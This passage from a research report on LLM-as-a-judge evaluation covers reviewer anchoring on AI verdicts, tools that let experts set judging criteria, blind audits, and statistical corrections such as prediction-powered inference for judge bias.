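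### What a wrong verdict does to a reviewer

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that many people neither correct an error nor accept it, although the example assumes they do one or the other. They asked 150 people in Spain to assess the guilt of three defendants from witness testimony, with support from a supposed AI system. In the last case, the system's assessment contradicted the testimony. About half gave their own judgment before seeing the assessment, and the others gave it afterward.

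On that case, 66.2 percent of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. But when those who judged first then saw the assessment and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2 percent made the right final decision, not significantly more than the 34.2 percent in the other group. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. Among those who judged first, 31.3 percent made the right decision in all three cases where the system was wrong, compared with 29.5 percent of the others.

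Only 25 of the 150 participants in this work's first experiment adopted the system's wrong assessment, although *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites the work as evidence that people blindly agree with a system that answers first. Another 67 chose a medium probability of guilt, which was neither the system's answer nor the right one. The system's error seems to have made people doubt a judgment that many could make correctly on their own. In a log of decisions, these 67 people would appear to have overruled the system.

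The participants were laypeople and the AI was fictitious, so the rates may not apply to LLM judges. Officials may defer more in their daily work than the participants did. Agudo and colleagues cite RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan officials use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although 18 percent of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend.

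An LLM judge can also argue for its verdict. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. People saw each answer with an argument GPT-4o had written for it, one it had written against it, or both. Arguments against correct answers lowered their average rating by 1.39 points on one set of questions and 1.08 on another. Arguments for wrong answers raised their average rating by 0.47 and 0.45. In one case, GPT-4o argued that a bedroom was an implausible place to listen to the radio in private because many people share one. The questions required no specialist knowledge, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain why the arguments swayed people.

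Replacing the person with a second model doesn't avoid the problem. Palta and colleagues found similar shifts when they gave the same arguments to 17 LLMs, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores make LLM judges less independent too.

### People working alone get tired

Hiding the model's verdict brings back the ordinary weaknesses of human judgment. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through seven batches of texts. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, which may mean that the annotators had started labeling without much thought. Two of them produced more long runs from the fifth batch onward, and agreement fell most steeply in those batches.

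People also use scales differently. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), one rater's average score for speech clarity was 3.74 and another's was 4.85. An automated judge doesn't tire or have moods, but the paper notes that this makes it stable, not necessarily accurate.

A model's verdicts may also be more accurate than those of unaided people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI rater check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI rater, which could search the web, was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people and 80.6 percent for a majority vote among them.

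People were right on 71.3 percent of the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, and the AI was right on 60.5 percent. Sending only those sentences to people and keeping the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

### Help that a reviewer can check

Jain and colleagues also tried nine ways of helping people with these difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together, they were right on 86 percent of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, up from 71.3 percent without help. But on the sentences it had misjudged, they did significantly worse than without help. When people saw only search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose to 79.3 percent where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong (64.0 percent, against 61.5 without help).

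With this evidence and majority votes, the combined system reached 91.3 percent. Practice may explain some of the gain over 89.3 percent, because the evidence group worked later and may have included people from the earlier rounds. After more practice, the combined system reached 90.3 percent with people who had no help. By then the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. So a team can't assume that help that worked for new reviewers will keep working.

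To account for such results, Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves a decision only if it lets a person verify the answer. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out, a person can check a line drawn through the maze in seconds, but a list of the features that influenced the AI doesn't show whether the claim is true. Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by this standard. People with AI help beat both the AI alone and people working alone in all five results where the explanation allowed such a check, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so the pattern is promising but isn't an independent test of their argument.

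If an LLM judge fails a product description for containing an invented quotation, it could show the quotation next to the customer reviews so that the person approving the verdict can search the reviews for it. A paragraph explaining why the tone deserves 3 out of 5 gives that person much less to check.

Critiques also point to a particular place in an output, so they can help for the same reason. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave code reviewers draft critiques from CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to find faults. With these drafts, reviewers wrote more complete reviews than they did alone and reported fewer invented bugs than the model alone.

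McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, reviewers who saw the critique lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second person did so for 6 percent of the answers rated flawless. The difference doesn't measure how much critiques helped reviewers find faults, because the 24 percent covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a persuasive but mistaken critique could have lowered some of the ratings.

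### What the safeguards cost

Reviewers can avoid anchoring on the model's verdict by judging before they see it, but this can take longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked an LLM's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts and agreed with it 70 to 80 percent of the time. When they labeled without seeing its answers, they took about 50 percent longer and agreement fell only slightly. Suggestions may therefore do little harm on some tasks, although this test was far smaller than that of Schroeder and colleagues, in which suggestions doubled the overlap with GPT-4's labels.

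The team also has to keep the first verdict, because in experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people who judged first lost their advantage once they could revise their answer. Likewise, the first scores from the graders of business answers are better evidence about the judge than their later approval of its scores. When the person and the AI disagree, Agudo and colleagues suggest having a third person or a committee look at the case.

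If people judge every output blind, they give up most of the savings from automation, so many teams audit a sample. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, three annotators each marked 150 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 419 of the 450 answers. The judge had passed 22 answers that people failed and failed 9 that people passed, so its pass rate for the sample was about 3 points too high. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) found 93 percent agreement using 100 blind verdicts from one person, which took less work but gave a less precise estimate.

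Blind audits can also reveal that people would not have agreed with a judge. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the judge's scores correlated at 0.58 with the average of three blind raters on an image task, but at only 0.17 and 0.16 on two writing tasks. The writing tasks were subjective, and disagreement among the raters limits how high those correlations could be.

A team can use a blind audit to test the judge and planted errors to test the reviewers. To plant errors, it takes outputs whose correct verdicts it knows, shows reviewers the opposite verdicts, and counts how many they correct. If it hides 40 wrong verdicts among 1,000 and reviewers catch 20, their catch rate is about 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 35 to 65 percent. If they also corrected 100 of the judge's own errors, the judge probably made about 200, and the reviewers missed about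 100.

This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert bugs into code, and people found these harder to catch than the bugs that earlier reviewers had noticed in ordinary answers. Checks can also be too easy. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in questions on which nearly everyone agreed. Workers failed 11.6 percent of them, with no significant difference between the groups, so these questions could not be used to measure how far the suggestions had moved the other labels.

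Software can easily log how often reviewers overrule the judge, but the number is hard to interpret. Reviewers who overrule 10 percent of verdicts could be catching every error of a judge that is right 90 percent of the time, or half the errors of one that is right 80 percent of the time. They may also be overruling correct verdicts. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people adjusted 64 percent of an algorithm's recommendations when the error was small and 60 percent when it was large. The overrule rate is more useful alongside a blind audit. If blind readers disagree with the judge on 20 percent of outputs and reviewers overrule it on 10 percent, reviewers may be accepting about half of the verdicts they would have disputed without anchoring.

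Warnings are also easy to add, but the evidence for them is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that laypeople in a simulated medical task adopted less of an AI's bias after a warning. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the AI could be wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much.

### Does the review change the result?

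A review step works if the final verdicts are more accurate than the judge's were. To measure this, a team needs a random sample of outputs for which experts have decided the correct verdict without seeing the judge's. It should then count both the errors that reviewers correct and the correct verdicts they overturn. If the judge gets 800 of 1,000 verdicts right, and reviewers correct 100 of its errors but overturn 100 of its correct verdicts, they have changed a fifth of the verdicts and left accuracy at 80 percent. If they correct the same 100 errors but overturn only 20 correct verdicts, accuracy rises to 88 percent.

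More accurate verdicts may not change how systems rank. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) cites an analysis of TREC's 2024 exercise that found limited benefit from adding people to the loop.

Reviewers control a model's verdicts only to the extent that they approve wrong ones less often than correct ones. Suppose they approve 97 percent of the model's correct verdicts and 95 percent of its wrong ones. If 80 percent of the verdicts were correct before review, 80.3 percent of the approved ones will be correct.

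## How can people set the criteria while a model applies them?

To avoid anchoring on an LLM judge's verdicts, people could first decide what matters and then have the judge look for it in every output. Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, built a prototype annotation tool around this division of labor, described in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Dietz reports no experiment with users, so nobody has measured whether the tool saves time or leads to better verdicts.

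### From a highlighted sentence to a ranking

Dietz demonstrates the tool on reports that 59 AI systems wrote about the rising demand for avocados. An expert reads a report and highlights a passage or writes a note. In the demonstration, the expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and adds the note "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity".

An LLM then combines the passage and the note into a nugget, phrased as a question that a report either answers or doesn't. Here the question is how rising global demand for avocados has contributed to crime and law-enforcement problems in Mexico. The LLM may rephrase what the expert marked but may not suggest new nuggets. The expert can edit the question and puts it in one of three categories. A must-have nugget is one that a report needs to be acceptable, a should-have nugget is useful but optional,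 and an avoid nugget describes something wrong or off-topic.

Before saving the nugget, the expert can preview which reports match it. The tool shows a quote from each matching report and a grade from 1 (on the same topic) to 5 (fully covered). The first wording matched 21 of 59 reports. After the expert shortened it to ask how demand for avocados contributes to crime, it matched 25 of 58. Dietz doesn't explain why the total fell by one.

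Finally, the expert looks at how the systems rank on the nuggets. The tool lets the expert change each category's weight, switch nuggets off, or rank the systems on a single nugget.

### A weighted score for two answers

Suppose two systems answer a question about what the avocado boom has done to Mexico:

- Answer A: "Exports have raised growers' incomes, but orchards have replaced forest."
- Answer B: "Exports have raised growers' incomes and attracted criminal groups. Avocados are also full of healthy fats."

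Dietz's demonstration gives must-have nuggets a weight of 5 and should-have nuggets a weight of 1. If an avoid nugget costs one point, the scores are:

| Nugget | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must have: growers earn more | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Must have: orchards replace forest | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Should have: demand attracts criminal groups | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoid: nutrition advice | −1 | 0 | −1 |
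| Total, out of 11 | | 10 (0.91) | 5 (0.45) |

Each answer contains two of the three wanted nuggets, so without weights or the penalty they would tie.

The total doesn't quite match the definition of a must-have nugget. An answer that lacks one should be unacceptable, but Answer B lacks one and still earns 0.45. An answer could even make up for a missing must-have nugget with six more should-have nuggets. A team that considers must-have nuggets strictly necessary should fail any answer that lacks one and use the weighted score only to rank the rest. Raising the must-have weight has a similar effect. When Dietz raised it from 5 to 100, the ranking of the systems changed.

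The table also treats every match as complete. *DoGMaTiQ* describes yes-or-no matching as the most intuitive approach and a grade from 0 to 5 as an alternative. If a judge gave Answer A only 2 out of 5 for the forest nugget because the answer doesn't say how much forest was lost, A would earn 2 points for that nugget instead of 5, and its score would fall to 0.64.

### Does control stay with the expert?

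The expert chooses the nuggets, but the matching model decides whether a particular sentence satisfies one. Pradeep and colleagues measured how differently people and a model make that decision. For the 20 queries with nuggets written entirely by people, the assessors and GPT-4o marked the same answers:

| | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 33.6% | 24.6% |
| Partly supported | 3.5% | 17.6% |
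| Not supported | 62.9% | 57.8% |

GPT-4o agreed with only about two-thirds of the assessors' "fully supported" marks. It often chose "partly supported" instead, which gets no credit under Pradeep and colleagues' strict scoring. With half credit for partial support, the gap between the assessors' scores and GPT-4o's would shrink from 9 points to 2. So whoever sets the rule for partial credit has a lot of influence over the scores, even if an expert wrote every nugget.

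Keeping people in charge of the nuggets still seems to help. Pradeep and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare system rankings on individual queries. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On the 36 queries whose nuggets assessors had edited, the fully automated rankings had an average tau of 0.490 with the assessors' rankings. When GPT-4o matched answers against the edited nuggets instead, tau rose to 0.662. Part of this gain occurred because the assessors' rankings used the same edited nuggets.

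Human assessors also called a smaller share of their nuggets vital than GPT-4o did of its own, 59 percent compared with 70 percent for the same 20 queries.

A judge may also miss conventions that people never wrote down. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) applied an identically worded criterion for engaging replies to two sets of conversations. LLM judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the human raters on the first set and 0.01 to 0.31 below on the second. The first set's raters gave the top level much more often, but the criterion contained no instruction to score that set more generously.

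Dietz's experts also see model outputs before they write anything. They never see a proposed verdict or nugget, which removes one source of anchoring. Dietz also recommends hiding the systems' names and randomizing the order of reports. But highlighting passages makes it easier to record what the reports contain than what they all lack. Pradeep and colleagues' assessors wrote nuggets from source documents instead, so they could include a fact that no system had mentioned.

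### When the wording is too narrow or too broad

A nugget that is worded too narrowly misses reports that make the same point differently. If the wording is too broad, the nugget matches almost every report and can't separate good ones from bad. Dietz's expert dropped the word "Mexico" when shortening the avocado question, so the new version could match a report about crime in another country. That is an improvement only if the expert cares about crime wherever it happens.

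*Rubrics Carry the Standard* found that a rubric's content affected a judge's strictness more than the choice of judge model did, so experts who control the wording have real influence. But it also cites research in which edits meant to preserve a criterion shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9 percent. Because the effects of wording are hard to foresee, experts need to test each version.

Dietz's preview helps with this, but it mainly exposes wording that is too broad, because it shows quotes from the matching reports. With 21 of 59 reports matching, any report the judge wrongly rejected is among the other 38. The tool does check whether a nugget matches the passage that inspired it, but to find other misses, the expert has to open some of the unmatched reports.

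The tool also counts how many systems cover each nugget and labels a nugget "discriminative" if 10 to 80 percent of them cover it. In the demonstration, three of seven nuggets were discriminative and four were "hard", which Dietz takes as a sign that the set may be too strict. But a nugget can also be hard because nearly every system left out something important, so the expert can't tell from the count alone whether the nugget or the systems are at fault.

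### Criteria in a text box

Other tools let people control different parts of an LLM judge. For *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight practitioners as each used EvaluLLM, an IBM tool, to find the best model for writing news headlines. The practitioners were experts in evaluating models, not in a subject such as nutrition.

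EvaluLLM users describe what makes an output good in a free-text box. An LLM judge uses this description to compare outputs in pairs, and the tool ranks the models by win rate, the share of comparisons each one wins. Users can check the judge by picking the best outputs themselves with the models' names hidden.

Participants liked the freedom of the text box but also wanted templates to start from. One struggled because he had to define criteria before seeing any headlines. Others wanted separate results for each criterion, since a win rate doesn't show whether a headline won for being accurate or catchy. They also wanted to see the prompt the judge received and to refine their criteria on a small sample before running the full evaluation.

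### EvalAssist and the many meanings of "inclusive"

A later IBM tool, EvalAssist, gives users more structure. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) had 15 IBM employees write criteria for three tasks: choosing good summaries, deciding whether an invitation to an office party was inclusive, and checking whether a chatbot's answers stuck to a company document. Participants did each task twice, once by direct assessment, where the judge placed each output on a scale the participant had defined, and once by pairwise comparison, where it chose the better of two outputs.

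Participants ran 131 evaluations, averaging about 0.7 more per task with direct assessment than with pairwise comparison. The most common change under direct assessment was making a definition more specific (37 percent), then switching to another judge model (18 percent). Seven participants preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison, and the rest said it depended on the task.

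Participants' criteria for the same task could be nearly opposite. Some thought an inclusive invitation should name many cultures' holidays, while others thought it should name none. One participant checked whether the gift exchange stayed within a $40 budget. A judge could apply each person's criteria perfectly and still give different verdicts on the same email, depending on whose criteria it used.

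Some criteria became so specific that they worked for only one article. One required the summary to give the price and date for a dress sold at auction. Other criteria left the judge to decide what "inclusive" meant. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest showing users more varied examples, which would quickly reveal that a criterion like the dress requirement doesn't apply to most articles.

Some participants changed their expected verdicts after reading the judge's explanations, even though they had written the criteria themselves. One said the judge had exposed gaps in a hasty assessment, so some of these changes may have been improvements. But such changes also raise the measured agreement between participants and the judge, even when the judge hasn't changed. Another participant complained that the judge "didn't enforce my criteria".

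The hidden prompts also confused some participants, who told the judge to consider each output independently even when its task was to compare two outputs. EvalAssist warns users when a judge's answer changes with the order of the options, which happened in 35 percent of evaluations. The study was small, but Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *EvalAssist*, report that the tool has had several hundred users within IBM.

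### Starting from examples

People can often spot a bad output without being able to say what is wrong with it. Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues (2025) saw this in *MetricMate* when they gave six people 50 outputs from a chatbot that questions patients before a hospital visit. In 20-minute sessions, participants recognized poor replies but had trouble turning their reactions into criteria. They also disagreed with each other. Two liked the chatbot's small talk because it showed empathy, while another wanted it to skip the sympathy and get to the point.

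MetricMate lets users sort outputs into groups before they can explain the difference. An LLM then describes what distinguishes the groups and suggests criteria. It can also split a criterion such as "friendly" into smaller checks, such as whether the reply includes a greeting. Users see examples that pass and fail each check and can overturn a verdict. The tool adds the corrected verdicts to the judge's prompt as examples for the full run.

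This gives users more help than Dietz's tool, but they may accept the model's explanation of their groups without working out their own. If someone separated the chatbot's replies by whether they contained a useful question, and the replies that did were also short, they might receive a suggestion about length. The six participants only walked through an early design, and a formal user study was still to come.

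### Who has the final say in a team?

Experts can disagree about the criteria before an LLM judge applies them. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had worked on teams that evaluated LLMs. Developers or project leads often made the final choice of criteria. One participant said they "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do", which makes the standard depend on the judge's abilities.

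Chiang and colleagues watched four teaching experts use MultEval, a tool in which team members propose changes and an administrator accepts or rejects them. The experts wrote criteria alone for 10 minutes and then worked together for 30. One expert estimated that the group had produced seven criteria together and that working alone would have produced two or three.

They were less sure how to word them. One suspected that small changes in wording made no difference to the judge, but the group didn't have time to test this. They also disagreed about the administrator's role. Some expected the administrator to decide which criteria to keep, while the person who took the job considered it purely logistical. A team should settle this before a serious disagreement arises, especially if its tool gives one person the power to delete criteria.

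### Approving an evaluation that an agent built

One-Eval automates more of the setup. A user describes an evaluation in a sentence, and an AI agent chooses existing benchmarks, downloads and configures them, and selects the metrics. At checkpoints, the user can approve the plan, change it or add a private benchmark.

*One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested its evaluation-planning agent on 100 requests without human correction. The agent found at least one candidate benchmark for 99 requests, configured the data correctly for 85, and completed the full plan, including metrics, for 84. The test stopped before any model was evaluated and didn't measure whether human checkpoints improve the plans.

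An evaluation plan that runs correctly may still test the wrong thing. One user asked for broad general knowledge and "some light reasoning", and the agent's plan included MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A user who knows the benchmark would probably remove it, but one who only recognizes the name might approve it. By approving a plan, the user also indirectly approves the criteria built into each benchmark, because someone else wrote its questions and correct answers.

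The tools leave different decisions to their users:

| Tool | Users can change | The tool or its materials fix |
|---|---|---|
| Dietz's prototype | Nuggets, wording, categories, weights | How the judge matches and grades nuggets |
| EvaluLLM | Task prompt, models, judge, free-text criteria | Pairwise comparison, overall win rate |
| EvalAssist | Criteria, scales, judge, direct or pairwise assessment | The judge's underlying prompts |
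| MetricMate | Criteria, smaller checks, judge, verdicts on examples | Pass-or-fail format, the judge's underlying prompt |
| MultEval | Criteria and proposals, with final approval by an administrator | How the judge interprets the criteria |
| One-Eval | Request, benchmarks, metrics | Questions and answers in existing benchmarks |

In EvalGen and EvalLM, too, users can edit the criteria, but a model does much of the interpreting. Anyone choosing among these tools needs to know what each one holds fixed. For example, a hospital that must reject any summary containing personal information can't rely on an overall win rate, because a summary could break the rule and still win most of its comparisons.

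### Ten expert hours for 1,000 outputs

Preparing separate nuggets for every question takes a lot of time. At the pace of TREC's assessors, four queries would take ten hours. If 45 systems answered each query, as in the part of the TREC exercise that people judged, those nuggets would apply to 180 answers. Separate nuggets make sense when many systems answer the same few questions, but if 1,000 outputs respond to 1,000 different inputs, a team needs criteria that apply to all of them.

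Suppose a shop has 1,000 product descriptions, and an expert needs three minutes to check one against the product details and reviews. The expert could divide ten hours like this:

| Step | Descriptions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing: list criteria from the brief alone | 0 | 30 minutes |
| Reading: take notes on a random sample | 60 | 3 hours |
| Writing: turn notes into criteria, categories and weights | 0 | 1 hour |
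| Checking: compare the judge's verdicts with the notes and revise the wording | The same 60 | 1 hour |
| Checking: plant faults in copies of good descriptions | 20 of the same 60 | 30 minutes |
| Checking: grade new descriptions without seeing the judge's verdicts | 80 | 4 hours |

This comes to 3 hours of reading, 1.5 hours of writing and 5.5 hours of checking. The expert reads 140 different descriptions, 14 percent of the total. The first 60 are enough for a 95 percent chance of including at least one description with a fault that affects 5 percent of them.

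The judge needs far less time. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), an automated system took two to three seconds to write roughly 12 nuggets for a pair of chatbot answers and check both answers against them. At three seconds per description, the judge would finish all 1,000 in 50 minutes.

The planted faults test the judge on criteria that descriptions rarely break. If 5 percent of descriptions contain an invented quotation, the blind sample of 80 will include only about four such descriptions. Planting invented quotations in 20 good descriptions gives the judge 20 more to catch.

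If several experts share the ten hours, meetings use them up quickly. The 90-minute MultEval session took six hours of expert time because four people attended. Two experts could write their first lists separately, split the reading, and meet only to settle the criteria. If they met for an hour, that would take two hours of expert time, which is all the plan allows for turning notes into criteria and revising their wording.

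The expert should grade the blind sample in two batches of 40. If the first batch shows that the judge misapplies a criterion, the expert can reword it, rerun the judge and use the second batch as a fresh test. Agreement on 36 of those 40 would be 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 77 to 96 percent. If the first batch leads to no changes, all 80 descriptions count as the test, and 90 percent agreement would have a narrower interval of about 81 to 95 percent. Correcting the judge's overall pass rate may take more than 80 labels.

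## How many human labels does an automated score still need?

The ten-hour plan left the team with 80 descriptions that an expert had graded without seeing the judge's verdicts. Those labels show roughly how often the judge and the expert agree. But a team usually wants to report the share of descriptions that are good, and a judge that agrees with people most of the time can still get that share wrong.

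### Bias at 82 percent agreement

Suppose a system writes 10,000 product descriptions and 60 percent of them are good. An LLM judge passes 90 percent of the good ones and fails 70 percent of the bad ones. Out of every 1,000 descriptions:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Bad | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

The judge is right on 820 of the 1,000, so its agreement with a careful human grader is 0.82. It reports a pass rate of 0.66, although the true rate is 0.60. The difference of +0.06 is the judge bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give this formula for it:

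judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

Here b is the true pass rate, p is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and q is the share of bad outputs that it fails. In this case the bias is 0.30 × 0.40 − 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06. Agreement depends on the sum of the two kinds of mistake (0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18), while bias depends on their difference. A judge that passed 9 bad outputs and failed 9 good ones in every 100 would also make 18 percent errors but have no bias.

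Running the judge on more outputs doesn't help. With 10,000 verdicts, the 95 percent confidence interval around the judge's score is narrow, from about 65.1 to 66.9 percent, but it misses the true rate by 5 points.

### When bias changes a ranking

The bias usually differs between systems, even when the judge's error rates stay fixed, so a team that only wants to rank systems can't assume it cancels out. The same judge would score a system with 90 percent good outputs at 84 percent, a bias of −6 points instead of +6. The better system would still come first, but its lead would shrink from 30 points to 18.

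The order can change when the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose a second system is slightly better than the first but writes in a plain style that the judge tends to mark down:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 64% |
| Good outputs that the judge passes | 90% | 77.5% |
| Bad outputs that the judge fails | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Pass rate that the judge reports | 66% | 53% |
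| Judge bias | +6 points | −11 points |

The judge scores A 13 points above B, although B is 4 points better. It agrees with the human labels 82 percent of the time for both systems, so the agreement rate does not reveal the error.

Dorner and colleagues calculate how much an automated judge's errors can bias a system's score. At 82 percent agreement, the bias can be anything from −18 to +18 points, depending on how many errors raise the score and how many lower it. Without knowing more about the judge, a team can therefore trust its ranking of two systems only if their scores differ by more than 36 points. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, and to rank them reliably the judge would need more than 99 percent agreement on every system.

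The problem is worse when the systems are better than the judge. Suppose the judge's answers serve as the key for a yes-or-no test, and every system gets right whatever the judge gets right, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers counts as a mistake, so the best system comes last. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ranking of the top ten models changed a lot. Llama's accuracy on the test was 79 percent.

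Low agreement can also be harmless. In another of their experiments, a simulated judge gave the correct answer only 60 percent of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It preserved the ranking of the systems almost perfectly because its mistakes didn't favor any of them.

### Correcting the average with a few human labels

The usual remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in two steps. An evaluation team first averages the judge's verdicts on a large number of outputs. It then has people label a small random sample that the judge also grades, and adds the average difference (human minus judge) to the first average.

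Let h be the human verdict on an output and j the judge's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With n labeled outputs and N others that only the judge has graded, the estimate is:

estimate = (average of j over the N outputs) + (average of h − j over the n outputs)

In the worked example, the judge passes 66 percent of the large set. In a typical sample of 100, people pass 60 and the judge passes 66, so the correction is −6 points and the estimate is 60 percent.

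The judge helps correct for variation between samples. Suppose people pass 65 of the 100 outputs and the judge passes 70 of them. Human labels alone would put the pass rate at 65 percent. But the judge passes only 66 percent of outputs in general, so this sample was probably better than average. PPI starts with the judge's overall rate of 66 percent and subtracts the 5-point gap between the judge and people on the sample, which gives 61 percent.

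The estimate is right on average, whatever the judge's bias, as long as the labeled outputs are a random sample. Its variance, which determines how much it moves from one sample to another, has two parts:

variance = Var(j)/N + Var(h − j)/n

The first part comes from the judge's average and almost disappears when N is large. The second comes from estimating the bias, and it shrinks only with more human labels or with a judge whose verdicts follow the human ones more closely.

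The same approach works for some measures beyond simple pass rates. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends it to Precision@K, the share of a search engine's top K results that are relevant. Standard PPI doesn't fit because people label single documents, but Precision@K is calculated for a whole query.

### How many labels does the judge save?

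With a poor judge, plain PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone. A weighted version avoids this by using only part of the judge's information:

estimate = (average of h over the n outputs) + w × (average of j over the N outputs − average of j over the n outputs)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. If the judge's verdicts are unlimited, its average over the large set is exact, and the variance is:

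[Var(h) − 2w Cov(h, j) + w² Var(j)] / n

The variance of the combined estimate is smallest when w = Cov(h, j)/Var(j). At that weight it is Var(h)(1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between human and judge verdicts, compared with Var(h)/n for human labels alone. With the judge, n human labels therefore give the same precision as n/(1 − r²) human labels would without it.

In the worked case:

- Var(h) = 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24
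- Var(j) = 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244
- Cov(h, j) = 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.66 = 0.144
- r² = 0.144² / (0.24 × 0.2244) = 0.385

The best weight is about 0.64. Since 1/(1 − 0.385) is about 1.63, 100 human labels combined with the weighted automated scores give an estimate as precise as 163 human labels alone. With plain PPI, the equivalent is 136. In the lucky sample above, the weighted estimate is 62.4 percent, which is further from the truth than plain PPI's 61 percent, but over many samples the weighted estimate has smaller errors.

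The number of labels a team needs depends mostly on how precise the score has to be:

| 95% margin of error | Human labels alone | With unlimited judge verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 93 | 57 |
| ±5 points | 369 | 227 |
| ±3 points | 1,025 | 630 |
| ±2 points | 2,305 | 1,418 |

If the 1,000 descriptions are a sample of what the system normally writes, the expert's 80 labels would give a margin of error of about 10.7 points on their own, or 8.6 points with the judge's verdicts on the other 920. Comparing systems takes more labels. The gap between A and B is 4 points, and to estimate it to within 4 points, the team would need about 1,130 labels per system without the judge or 675 with it. Those figures assume separate inputs for each system, and testing both on the same inputs would usually reduce them.

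High agreement doesn't guarantee that a team will need fewer human labels, either. Suppose that 90 percent of a system's outputs are good and a judge passes 90 percent of them at random, without reading any. As in the kappa example, it agrees with people 82 percent of the time by chance. It has no bias, but its correlation with their verdicts is zero, so the team would need exactly as many human labels as before. Teams should therefore report r², or at least the judge's separate error rates on good and bad outputs, alongside agreement.

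### Why a weaker judge can at best halve the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human labels a judge can save. If the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50 percent but no higher than the evaluated system's true pass rate, then r² is at most 0.5, and no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed for the same precision by more than half. The result covers pass-or-fail verdicts where items are chosen at random for human labeling, and it holds no matter how many verdicts the judge gives.

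The condition is meant to describe a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This is common when a laboratory tests a new model that may be better than any available judge. The comparison makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, as in a test where the judge must work out the answer itself.

The proof first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no method can beat optimally weighted PPI in this setting. The saving therefore depends only on r². Dorner and colleagues then fix the judge's agreement and the system's pass rate, so that only the split of the judge's errors between good and bad outputs can vary. They check every split that could give the highest r² and find that none gives an r² above 0.5.

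Suppose, for example, that a system gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The most useful judge that makes 100 mistakes catches all 100 bad outputs but also fails 100 good ones, so half of its fail verdicts are wrong. In this case r² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8 labels. That figure gets close to 2 only when both the system and the judge are nearly perfect. If both were 99 percent accurate, it would be 1.98.

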